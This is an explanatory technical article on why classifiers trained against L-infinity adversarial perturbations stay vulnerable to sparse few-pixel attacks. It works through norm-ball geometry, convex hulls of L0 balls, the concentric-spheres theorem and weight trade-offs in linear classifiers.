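# Why L-infinity adversarial training leaves image classifiers vulnerable to sparse attacks

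## What L-infinity training protects against and what a sparse attack does

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still give it its original label. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images instead of clean ones. Most of this work concerns L-infinity perturbations, which make a small change to every colour value at once. A network that resists these perturbations can still fail when an attacker recolours a few pixels.

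The gap is large on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks networks by how many test images they still classify correctly when an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps on its scale. An ordinary network gets 94.8% of clean images right and none under this attack. The best network in the table gets 73.7% right under attack, and five smaller L-infinity-trained networks get between 55.5% and 67.7%. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests the same five networks against an attacker who may change only 20 of the 1,024 pixels, but to any colour. On samples of 1,000 or 2,000 test images, the five get between 3.1% and 8.5% right. The one by Wang and colleagues drops from 67.3% to 3.1%.

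### Measuring a change to an image

A classifier takes an image as a vector, a list of numbers called coordinates. Each coordinate is one colour value, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so it has 3,072 coordinates. MNIST, the other dataset that matters in this debate, contains grey images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels and one coordinate per pixel. The perturbation, usually written δ, is the altered image minus the original, coordinate by coordinate.

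There are four common ways to say how large a perturbation is. Take an image with only four coordinates and two perturbations of it, one that changes two entries a lot and one that changes all four a little:

| Size | What it measures | (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed entries | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.2 |
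| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The first perturbation is larger by every measure except L0. L0 does not depend on the size of the changes, so doubling every change doubles the other three measures but leaves L0 the same.

An attack is only meaningful if the perturbation is limited. This limit is the budget, and the set of all perturbations within it is the ball. (Some papers use "budget" for the set itself.) With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the second perturbation in the table lies inside the ball and the first lies outside; with an L0 budget of 2, the reverse is true. The altered image must also be valid, with every value between 0 and 1, and the budget must be small enough that the correct label still applies. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker with an L-infinity budget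 above 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, about 0.03, is far below that.

For colour images, L0 can count either pixels or coordinates. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, count a pixel as changed if any of its colour values changes, and the few-pixel figures above follow the same convention. An attacker with 20 pixels therefore controls up to 60 coordinates, just under 2% of the image, and can set each one to 0 or 1. The farther of those two values is at least 0.5 from the original, about sixteen times the 8/255 step. Zhong and Liu mention broken pixels on LED screens and stickers on road signs as physical counterparts of such attacks.

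### Why robust accuracy is a ceiling

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right and that a given attack fails to flip. It may overstate the classifier's robustness, because an attack can miss harmful perturbations that exist, but it can't understate it, because any harmful perturbation the attack finds is real.

Measured robustness depends on the attack used. In a small demonstration in the documentation of Croce and colleagues, one network classifies 46 of 50 test images correctly before any attack. With the same budget throughout, its robust accuracy is 58% under a basic attack, 54% under a more careful one, and 52% when a version with a different objective is added. For its official figures, *RobustBench* relies on AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, some of which use the network's internals and some only its outputs. The benchmark also accepts lower figures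 from outside researchers with better attacks.

Zhong and Liu's Sparse-AutoAttack is an ensemble of sparse attacks. With a budget of 20 pixels, it leaves 5.2% of the images correctly classified by the Wang network. The newer attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reduces this to 3.1%. The accuracies measured under L-infinity and sparse attacks are both upper bounds on robustness, since better attacks could lower either one. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no perturbation in the ball changes the label.

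### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to make a loss small. The loss L is a number that is high when the network gives little weight to the right label y. Adversarial training makes the loss small at the worst point of the ball instead of at the image itself. Mądry and colleagues write this as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

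In the inner problem of the adversarial training formula, the attacker picks the perturbation δ from the allowed set S that maximizes the loss on an image x. In the outer problem, the trainer picks the parameters that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over images. S is the only part of the formula that specifies what the attacker may do.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD (strictly an ascent, since the attacker wants the loss to rise). For an L-infinity ball it runs as follows:

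1. Start at a random point inside the ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for each coordinate the direction in which a slight change would raise the loss.
3. Move every coordinate by the same fixed step in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient and ignoring its magnitude.
4. Pull any coordinate that has left the ball, or the valid range, back to the edge. Then return to step 2.

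For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. Seven steps can move a coordinate by up to 14 levels, nearly the ball's full width of 16. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the resulting image, and the attack starts over the next time that image comes up.

The loss surface has many separate peaks, so PGD could stop at one well below the highest. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the worst case that gradient-based attacks can find, though it cannot rule out an isolated higher peak.

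*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes the steepest way to raise the loss under each norm. Under L-infinity, it is to move every coordinate by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, as in step 3. Under L1, it is to put the entire step into the coordinate with the largest gradient. L-infinity training therefore uses small changes to nearly every pixel, and never a change as large as a black pixel turning white.

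A sparse attack, by contrast, must choose which pixels to change and what colour to give them, and there are more than 10^41 ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,024. According to Zhong and Liu, running PGD and cutting the result down to the permitted number of pixels tends to get stuck. The attack behind the 3.1% to 8.5% figures starts with 20 random pixels in random colours. At each step it swaps some of them for others, guided by the gradient, and keeps the swap only if it moves the classifier closer to a mistake. It stops when the label flips or after 10,000 steps.

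### What the training promises

If the worst-case loss is small throughout S, then by definition no perturbation in S fools the network. The formula does not constrain the loss for perturbations outside S. Even within S, protection is only partial in practice, because PGD finds approximate maxima and a network that has learned to resist them on its training images will not resist all of them on new ones. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, but only 45.8% under a 20-step attack within the L-infinity ball used in training.

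Still, the 2017 paper encouraged readers to hope for robustness beyond the L-infinity ball. It described the ball as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and left better stand-ins to future research. It also reported tests of its networks outside the ball, in which the MNIST network kept "significant resistance" to L2 perturbations, even large ones.

In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked the published L-infinity-trained MNIST network under several measures of perturbation size. Within its L-infinity budget of 0.3, the network still classified 88% of the images correctly. When the attacker could change 12 pixels, it classified none correctly, while an undefended network classified 19% correctly. They concluded that the defence "overfits" on the L-infinity metric, meaning that the L2 and L0 perturbations needed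 to fool the network were as small as for an undefended one. They took this as a sign that the network had not learned the features that define a digit.

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue that a classifier trained against L-infinity attacks has "performed exactly as intended" even if it is vulnerable to other attacks. They support this with a theorem about two classes of points that lie on two concentric spheres. The boundary that best resists L2 perturbations is a third sphere halfway between them. The boundary that best resists L-infinity perturbations comes very close to the inner sphere in places. Its L2 safety margin, relative to that of the halfway sphere, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions. Even a learner that solved the L-infinity problem perfectly would therefore be fragile under L2. Khoury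 and Hadfield-Menell add that the alternative models proposed by Schott and colleagues have the same problem, with one classifying 80% of images correctly under L2 attack but 8% under L-infinity attack. Tramèr and Boneh similarly call it unsurprising that their own L-infinity-trained MNIST network fails under L1 and L2 attacks, since it was trained only on L-infinity attacks.

Those who object to the word "overfitting" have the better case. It normally means doing well on the training data and badly on new data of the same kind, and an image with a repainted pixel is not the same kind of data. Mądry and colleagues had used the term more strictly, for networks that trained on a weak one-step attack and then failed against PGD within the same L-infinity ball. Schott and colleagues seem to have reconsidered the word. The abstract of their conference version, *Towards the first adversarially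 robust neural network model on MNIST*, drops "overfits" and states instead that the defence has lower L0 robustness than undefended networks.

Training only against L-infinity attacks explains why a network might gain nothing against sparse attacks. Without some further argument, it does not explain why a network would do worse than one with no defence. A theorem about concentric spheres provides one for L2 in one idealised geometry, but it does not cover L0. L-infinity training also does not always make networks more vulnerable to sparse attacks. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network still classifies only 0.1% of images correctly when the attacker can change 10 pixels, whereas L-infinity-trained networks classify 3% to 9% correctly even when the attacker can change 20, which is a modest gain.

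### Three possible causes

At least three things could produce the gap between dense and sparse robustness, and they predict different results.

One reason is that the L-infinity ball has a different shape from the set of sparse perturbations. Changing a single pixel by more than 8/255 puts an image outside an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, even if every other pixel is unchanged, so training never included such images. If this were the only reason, L-infinity training should leave sparse robustness roughly unchanged.

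L-infinity training may also affect which features the network relies on. Adversarial training rewards a network for using features that the training perturbations cannot erase, but a feature that survives faint noise across the whole image may still depend on a few pixels that a sparse attacker can overwrite. In that case, L-infinity training should make a network less robust to sparse attacks, and training against sparse attacks should make it less robust to dense noise.

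The last possibility is that the evaluation overestimates robustness. Many attacks follow the gradient, so they fail to find existing adversarial examples where the gradient is flat or points the wrong way, which is known as gradient masking. Part of a network's apparent robustness would then disappear under a different attack with the same budget.

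## The shapes of the L0, L1 and L-infinity balls around an image

The shape of the balls is the easiest of the three possible causes to examine, because we need only one image and some arithmetic, not a network.

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, and the valid images fill a box in that space with sides of length 1. The L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 is a much smaller cube around the image, with sides of 16/255, or about 0.063. At a corner of this cube, every coordinate has moved by the full 8/255. Changing 20 pixels leaves the other 1,004 unchanged, but it can move the 60 coordinates of the changed pixels all the way to the walls of the box.

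| Perturbation | Pixels changed | L1 size | L2 size | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of the 8/255 cube | 1,024 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Largest 20-pixel change | 20 | 60 | 7.7 | 1 |
| Largest change that lies in both balls | 20 | 1.9 | 0.24 | 0.031 |

The middle row assumes that all 60 coordinates move from one end of the scale to the other, so the largest single change is 32 times the L-infinity cap. If the 20 pixels start at mid-grey, the sizes are half as large.

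Neither the L0 ball nor the L-infinity ball contains the other. A corner of the L-infinity ball changes all 1,024 pixels, while the L0 ball allows changes to only 20. The L0 ball lets those 20 pixels take any color, which can exceed the L-infinity limit of 8/255. The two balls share only the perturbations that change at most 20 pixels by at most 8/255, and the largest of these has about 2% of the L1 norm of a corner. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) treats sets of this kind, which limit both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change, as a separate attack space.

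In practice, L1 and L-infinity attacks produce adversarial images where the two balls do not overlap. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, attacked undefended networks on four image datasets, once with an L1 budget and once with an L-infinity budget (2 and 2/255 for CIFAR-10). On all four, no adversarial image from either attack lay inside the other attack's ball.

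A larger cube would not solve the problem. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, use a standard chain of inequalities, which holds for every perturbation δ with d coordinates:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

If the L1, L2 and L-infinity balls have the same radius, the L-infinity ball contains the other two, so a classifier that is robust in it is robust in all three. But at a radius of 8/255, this only guarantees protection against L1 changes that add up to at most about 0.03, such as one coordinate moving by eight steps. The L0 ball doesn't fit inside the L-infinity ball in the same way, because L0 ignores the size of the changes. An L-infinity ball that contained every possible change to even one pixel would need a radius of at least 0.5, which would let an attacker turn the whole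 picture grey.

### The L0 ball as a union of flats

If the attacker has chosen which 20 pixels to change, only those pixels' 60 coordinates can vary, so the reachable images form a 60-dimensional slice of the box. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the L0 ball as a union of such slices, one for each of the more than 10^41 choices of pixels. All the slices contain the original image.

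Each flat extends to the walls of the box in 60 directions and has no width in the other 3,012. The cube covers at most 6.3% of the range of any one coordinate, so it contains at most about one part in 10^72 of the volume of a 20-pixel flat. L-infinity training never uses points from the rest of the flat, and it rarely uses points from the overlap, because PGD changes practically every coordinate at once.

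The L0 ball is also not convex. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If two images each differ from the original in 20 pixels, with no pixel in common, the image halfway between them differs in 40 pixels and lies outside the L0 ball of radius 20. The ball's convex hull, which is the smallest convex set that contains it, includes all such averages.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out what this hull looks like. They measure each change as a share of the room available in its direction. If a colour value is 0.2, raising it to 0.6 uses half of the room above it, and lowering it to 0.1 uses half of the room below. For an original value x and a new value y, the share is

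$$s(y) = \begin{cases} (y-x)/(1-x) & \text{if } y > x,\\ (x-y)/x & \text{if } y < x,\\ 0 & \text{if } y = x.\end{cases}$$

For a grey image and a budget of t pixels, the hull consists of all valid images whose shares add up to at most t. In a colour image, each pixel contributes only the largest of its three shares. The condition on the shares alone describes a solid with flat faces, similar to an L1 ball but stretched by a different amount in each direction. By the theorem, the hull is the intersection of this solid with the box of valid images.

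Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove this in two steps. First, the box and the L1-like solid are both convex and contain the L0 ball, so their intersection contains the ball's convex hull. Second, every corner of the intersection has at most t changed pixels, so it is in the L0 ball. A closed and bounded convex set is the hull of its corners, so the intersection lies inside the hull of the L0 ball.

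In three dimensions, suppose the original point is at the centre of a cube and the attacker can change two coordinates. The L0 ball then consists of three squares that cross at the centre. The squares have no volume, but their convex hull is the cube with its eight corners cut off, which has five-sixths of the cube's volume.

The convex hull of the 20-pixel L0 ball contains small changes to every pixel. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, it includes a change of up to about 2.5/255 in every coordinate, because each of the 1,024 pixels then uses just under 2% of the range available to it, and these shares add up to 20. A change of 8/255 in every coordinate always lies outside the hull, because the shares add up to about 64 on the same image and at least 32 on any image. The L-infinity ball is already convex, so averaging its points never produces a large change to a single pixel.

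### Why L1 stands in for L0, and where it is loose

Finding the smallest set of pixels that fools a classifier requires a search over combinations, which is computationally hard in general. The usual remedy is to limit the sum of the sizes of the changes instead of their number. *ℓ1-Norm Methods for Convex-Cardinality Problems*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford University, explains why this works. For one coordinate between −1 and 1, the count is 0 at zero and 1 everywhere else. The largest convex function that never exceeds this count is the absolute value, which rises in a straight line from 0 in the middle to 1 at either end. Adding up the absolute values of all coordinates gives the L1 size. If a coordinate can move further in one direction than the other, the slides divide each change by the maximum possible change in that direction, which gives the share that appears in the hull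 theorem.

*Best Convex Lower Approximations of the l0 Pseudonorm on Unit Balls* (Bittar, Chancelier and De Lara, 2021) proves that L1 is the tightest norm that stays below L0 on the unit ball of any Lp norm, the family that includes L1, L2 and L-infinity. According to the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), values of p above 1 do not favour sparse solutions, while values below 1 favour them more strongly than L1 does but leave the problem non-convex and hard to solve.

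However, the L1 ball on its own includes points outside the box of valid images. With an L1 budget of 12, which is common for CIFAR-10, an attacker could change a single coordinate by 12, although no valid change exceeds 1. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) ran an L1-based attack on a network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attack changed only 0.037% of the pixels on average and fooled the network almost every time. When they clipped the colours to the valid range, its success rate fell to 13%, because it had relied on a few changes too large for any valid image. Clipping affects dense attacks much less, because few of their small changes leave the valid range.

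The box also makes L1 attacks less sparse. Without it, the steepest L1 step changes only one coordinate. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives the best step inside the box. The attacker pushes the most sensitive coordinate to its limit, then the next one, until the L1 budget runs out. In an image with random colours, a coordinate can move on average half of its range in the useful direction, so a budget of 12 changes about 24 coordinates. Earlier attacks shrank the perturbation to fit the L1 ball and then clipped it to the box, which left part of the budget unused. Croce and Hein's corrected attack showed that previous work had overestimated robustness to L1 changes.

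The L1 ball of radius 12 is only loosely related to a few-pixel budget. It contains every change to four pixels, since their 12 coordinates can change by at most 12 in total, but it excludes most of the changes an attacker can make to 20 pixels. It also contains dense changes of up to just under 1/255 in every coordinate.

Even the L1-like solid in the hull theorem is a poor substitute for the hull without the box. With a few hundred coordinates, the two have practically the same volume, but Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that their worst cases can differ greatly. In their example, the score 2a − 3b + 7c starts at 3.95, at the point (−0.3, 0, 0.65). Each coordinate must stay between −1 and 1, and the attacker may change two of them. Changing a, b or c alone can lower the score by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively.

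| Set that the attacker may use | Reduction in the score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| L0 ball, or its hull | 11.55 + 3 | −10.6 |
| Whole box | 11.55 + 3 + 1.4 | −12 |
| L1-like solid without the box | 2 × 11.55 | −19.15 |

Without the box, the attacker can use the budget for two coordinates on c alone and push it to −2.65, far outside the valid range. This gives a worse estimate than dropping the two-coordinate limit altogether. The extra volume is negligible, but it lies in long, sharp tips, where a linear score reaches its extremes.

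### An L1 ball and an L-infinity ball together

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is robust to every change in the L1 ball of radius 12 and every change in the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255. Neither ball contains the other. The L1 ball would need a radius of 96.4 to contain the corners of the L-infinity ball, which is a cube, and would have to shrink to a radius of 8/255 to fit inside it. What does robustness to both sets of changes imply for L2, the norm between them?

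Croce and Hein answered this in 2019 with two formulas. The union of the balls contains every perturbation that is in at least one of them. With budgets ε₁ and ε∞ for the two balls, the shortest L2 distance from the image to a point outside the union is

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}$$

For ε₁ = 12, ε∞ = 8/255 and d = 3,072, this distance is 0.218. The perturbation there changes one coordinate by 8/255 and all the others by just under 1/255. It lies on the boundary of both balls, so increasing all its coordinates by any amount takes it outside both. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so robustness in the union of the two balls would guarantee L2 robustness to less than half that budget.

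The convex hull of the union is much roomier. The largest L2 ball inside it has radius

$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}}$$

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. Here the ratio is 382.5 and α is 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.614. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, print 0.6178 for the same budgets, a small difference that does not affect the argument. The fractional part hardly matters, and the radius is close to the square root of ε₁ times ε∞. The nearest point on the surface of the hull changes about 382 coordinates by about 8/255 each, which uses up both budgets at once. The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula, whereas the radius for the union shrinks as images get larger.

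The larger radius holds only for affine classifiers. An affine classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. Its boundary is flat, so the images that receive one label fill one side of it, which is a convex region. If that region contains both balls, it also contains every line segment from one ball to the other, and so the whole hull. A curved boundary can bend into the gap between a tip of the L1 ball and a face of the cube without touching either. The classifier would then give every image in both balls the same label but could still give a different label to an average of two of them.

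Most image networks fall between these cases because they are piecewise affine. The hull argument applies to such a network only where a single affine piece covers both balls. Croce and Hein conjectured in 2022 that it would still hold approximately, and based a training method on it. To test the conjecture, they briefly trained an L-infinity-robust network further with different pairs of budgets. Every pair implied an L2 radius of about 0.62 if robustness extended to the hull, but the radii ranged from 0.13 to 0.44 if it covered only the union. The measured L2 robustness was similar for all pairs, as expected from the hull argument. This is good evidence that the networks behave more like affine classifiers than they are guaranteed to, though it comes from one architecture and one attack.

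The hull is less useful for proofs about sparse changes. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested one CIFAR-10 network on the first 100 test images, and it classified 70 correctly. An exact method proved that no one-pixel change could alter the label of 61 of them. A method that followed the hull of the one-pixel ball through the layers certified none, because it has to approximate the network's nonlinear functions and the errors build up. On a simpler MNIST network, the same method certified 94 of 97.

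### The concentric-spheres theorem

The shape of the ball also affects which boundary is best. Göpfert and colleagues show that switching norms only rescales all distances to a flat boundary by a constant. But points at the same L2 distance from a curved boundary can be at very different L1 and L-infinity distances from it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about concentric spheres is an extreme case.

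Let the inner sphere have radius r₁ and the outer one radius r₂. The best boundary under a given norm consists of the points that are equally far from both classes in that norm, which under L2 gives the halfway sphere. Under L-infinity, growing a cube locates one point of the boundary, since a cube contains everything within a certain L-infinity distance of its centre:

1. Start at the north pole of the inner sphere, the point (0, …, 0, r₁).
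2. Rest a cube on the pole so that its bottom face touches the sphere there. If half the length of a side is Δ, the centre of the cube is (0, …, 0, r₁ + Δ).
3. Grow the cube until its top corners touch the outer sphere. One of these corners is (Δ, …, Δ, r₁ + 2Δ).
4. The centre is now at L-infinity distance Δ from both spheres, so it lies on the best L-infinity boundary.

The corner is on the outer sphere when its squared length equals r₂²:

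$$(d-1)\Delta^2 + (r_1+2\Delta)^2 = r_2^2$$

Multiplying out gives (d + 3)Δ² + 4r₁Δ + r₁² = r₂², and the positive solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{-2r_1 + \sqrt{4r_1^2 + (d+3)(r_2^2-r_1^2)}}{d+3}$$

*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) uses radii of 1 and 1.3 in its own thought experiment. With these radii and 3,000 dimensions, close to the size of a CIFAR-10 image, Δ is 0.0145. The step from the pole to the centre of the cube changes only one coordinate, so its L2 length is also 0.0145. The halfway sphere is 0.15 from the pole, about ten times as far. This difference grows with the number of dimensions, d, because the distance from a cube's centre to its corners grows in proportion to the square root of d, so in high dimensions even a tiny cube on the inner sphere reaches the outer one.

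The theorem compares L2 with L-infinity, so it doesn't cover sparse attacks, even though the short step changes a single coordinate. On these spheres, no classifier can be L0-robust. From any point on the inner sphere, an attacker can increase the magnitude of one coordinate until the point lands on the outer sphere, where it truly belongs to the other class. With radii of 1 and 1.3, this takes a change of at most 0.83.

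Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that, in general, no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. This rules out a boundary whose every point is ideally placed for both L2 and L-infinity, but not one that is moderately robust in both, and the spheres allow better than moderate robustness. Every data point is at least 0.15 from the halfway sphere in L2 and so, by the chain of inequalities, at least 0.15/√3000, or 0.0027, in L-infinity. No boundary can be farther than that from every point, because the two spheres are only 0.0055 apart in L-infinity along the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, and any boundary has to pass between them. A learner with an L-infinity budget just below 0.0027 could therefore choose the halfway sphere without losing any L2 robustness.

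The fragile boundary is thus one of several that satisfy an L-infinity requirement, and the theorem does not determine which one training will produce. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained networks on concentric spheres with a loss designed for L-infinity robustness, and the networks became less robust to L2 attacks as the number of dimensions grew. Their training led towards fragile boundaries, even though the geometry allowed better ones.

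### Robustness to both kinds of change is possible in principle

The same question arises for photographs. A classifier can resist both 8/255 noise and 20-pixel changes on a set of images as long as no altered image could have come from originals of two different classes. Two photographs can lead to the same altered image in only three ways:

- They differ by at most 16/255 in every coordinate, so that dense noise from both sides can meet in the middle.
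- They differ in at most 40 pixels, so that each attacker can repaint 20 of them.
- They differ by at most 8/255 everywhere except in 20 pixels, so that dense noise on one side can meet a sparse change on the other.

If two photographs differ by more than 16/255 in more than 40 pixels, the attacks cannot turn both into the same image, and a picture of a frog and a picture of a truck practically always differ by much more. A rule that gives every altered image the label of its original would then be robust to both attacks on all the images in the collection. The shapes of the balls don't determine whether a network can learn such a rule and apply it to new photographs.

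A network can be trained to be at least partly robust to both L-infinity and L1 attacks. Croce and Hein trained the same small CIFAR-10 network in several ways and attacked each version with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L1 budget of 12. After L-infinity training, the network classified 48.1% of images correctly under the L-infinity attack and 6.3% under the L1 attack. When each training step used the worst of an L1, an L2 and an L-infinity attack, it classified 45.7% correctly under the L-infinity attack and 48.6% under the L1 attack.

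Robustness can also extend beyond the ball used in training. The L-infinity-trained version classified 59.7% of images correctly under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5, although that budget allows a change to a single coordinate sixteen times as large as the L-infinity cap. This attack is easier to resist than a sparse one. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image moves each coordinate by about 2.3/255, which stays inside the cube.

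The shapes of the balls explain why L-infinity training gives no guarantee against sparse changes, but not why the trained networks fail against them. Those failures depend on how a network behaves outside the L-infinity cube, and therefore on how much weight it gives to individual pixels.

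## A linear classifier: robustness to small dense changes favours concentrated weights

A linear (or affine) classifier gives every coordinate a fixed weight, so simple arithmetic shows how much damage each kind of attack can do. If the right label y is +1 or −1, the margin on an image x is

$$y\,(w \cdot x + b)$$

where w is the list of weights and b is the constant added to the weighted sum. The classifier is right when the margin is positive, and an attacker has to push the margin below zero.

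### The worst-case margin

A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w · δ). Each coordinate contributes its own change times its weight, whatever the other coordinates do, and the best attack depends only on the budget:

- With an L-infinity budget ε, the attacker moves every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction. The margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.
- With an L1 budget ε, the attacker spends everything on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. The margin falls by ε times that weight.
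- With an L2 budget ε, the attacker moves the coordinates in proportion to their weights. The margin falls by ε times the Euclidean length of w.
- With a budget of k coordinates, the attacker also has to consider how much room each one has. If coordinate i can move by rᵢ before it leaves the valid range, changing it lowers the margin by up to |wᵢ|rᵢ. The attacker picks the k largest of these products.

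The first three results, which ignore the limits of the valid range, are cases of one formula:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b) \;=\; y\,(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\,\|w\|_*, \qquad \|w\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta$$

‖w‖\* is the dual norm, the largest change in the score that a budget of 1 can cause. The dual of L-infinity is L1, the dual of L1 is L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual. An L-infinity attacker can therefore change the score most when the absolute weights have a large sum, and an L1 attacker can change it most when at least one weight is large.

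### Two classifiers with the same clean margin

Suppose two classifiers use the same 100 features and both have a clean margin of 0.5 on an image. Classifier A has a weight of 1 on one feature and 0 on the rest. Classifier B has a weight of 0.1 on every feature.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 10 |
| Largest weight | 1 | 0.1 |
| Euclidean length of the weights | 1 | 1 |
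| Clean margin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin when every feature may move by 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Margin when one feature may move by 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Margin under an L2 budget of 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A resists the dense attack and fails against the sparse one, while B does the opposite. Both are equally hard for an L2 attacker to flip. A sparse attacker who moves each feature by a full unit would need to change six features to flip B.

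The trade-off applies to every linear classifier. Each squared weight is at most its own absolute value times the largest absolute weight in the list, so adding up all the squares gives

$$\|w\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|w\|_1\,\|w\|_\infty$$

If the Euclidean length of the weight vector stays fixed, reducing the sum of absolute weights raises the lower bound on the largest absolute weight. Concentrated weights protect well against an L-infinity attacker, but they also help a sparse attacker, who can shift the classifier's score a lot by changing only the few inputs with large weights.

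A third classifier might resist both attacks. One with ten equal weights of 0.316 also has length 1, and if its clean margin were also 0.5, it would keep a margin of 0.18 under either the dense or the one-feature attack. Whether it can have that clean margin depends on the data. Averaging A and B doesn't produce a classifier that resists both attacks, because the margins of any mixture under the two attacks add up to −0.1, so at least one of them is negative. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for one simple data distribution, no classifier of any kind beats chance on average against both attacks.

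Suppose that a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has equal weights on all the coordinates of n pixels and zero weights elsewhere, and that a sparse attack can change each coordinate of its chosen pixels by the full range of 1. If n is 1,024, an 8/255 attack lowers the margin by 96 times the size of one weight, and a 20-pixel attack lowers it by 60 times. The two attacks do equal damage when n is about 640. When n is 200, the sparse attack does more than three times as much damage as the dense one.

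### L-infinity training as a penalty on the sum of weights

The link between robust training and penalties on weights is older than adversarial training for deep networks. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin, or zero if the margin exceeds 1. They let an attacker disturb the training examples, with a total budget c for all of them together, and proved that minimizing the worst-case loss is the same as solving

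$$\min_{w,b}\; c\,\|w\|_* + \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)$$

where ‖w‖\* is the dual of the norm that limits the disturbances. The attacker can always raise the total loss by c‖w‖\*, by spending the whole budget on one example that the classifier already gets wrong. No other way of spending it does better, because the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls. The proof needs training data that no linear classifier can separate perfectly, as otherwise there might be no such example.

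Adversarial training gives each image its own budget, so this theorem doesn't quite describe it. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, supply the version with one budget per example. For any convex loss ℓ that never rises as the margin grows, including the hinge loss,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big) \;=\; \ell\big(y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)$$

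With an L-infinity ball, the penalty is still the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, but it is now inside the loss. Under the hinge loss, an example whose worst-case margin exceeds 1 therefore contributes no gradient to the weights, whereas an ordinary penalty always pushes them towards zero.

Statisticians have long used penalties of this kind to get models with few non-zero weights. The best-known example is the lasso, which fits a linear regression while penalizing the sum of the absolute weights. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the lasso with L-infinity adversarial training on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. As they varied the lasso's penalty strength and the adversarial budget, the two methods produced almost the same sequence of sparse solutions.

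When a model has more weights than training examples, many weight vectors can fit the data perfectly. If the L-infinity budget is below a certain threshold, adversarial training provably gives a perfect fit with the smallest possible sum of absolute weights. The lasso approaches that solution only as its penalty shrinks to zero. With an L2 budget, adversarial training instead gives the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean length.

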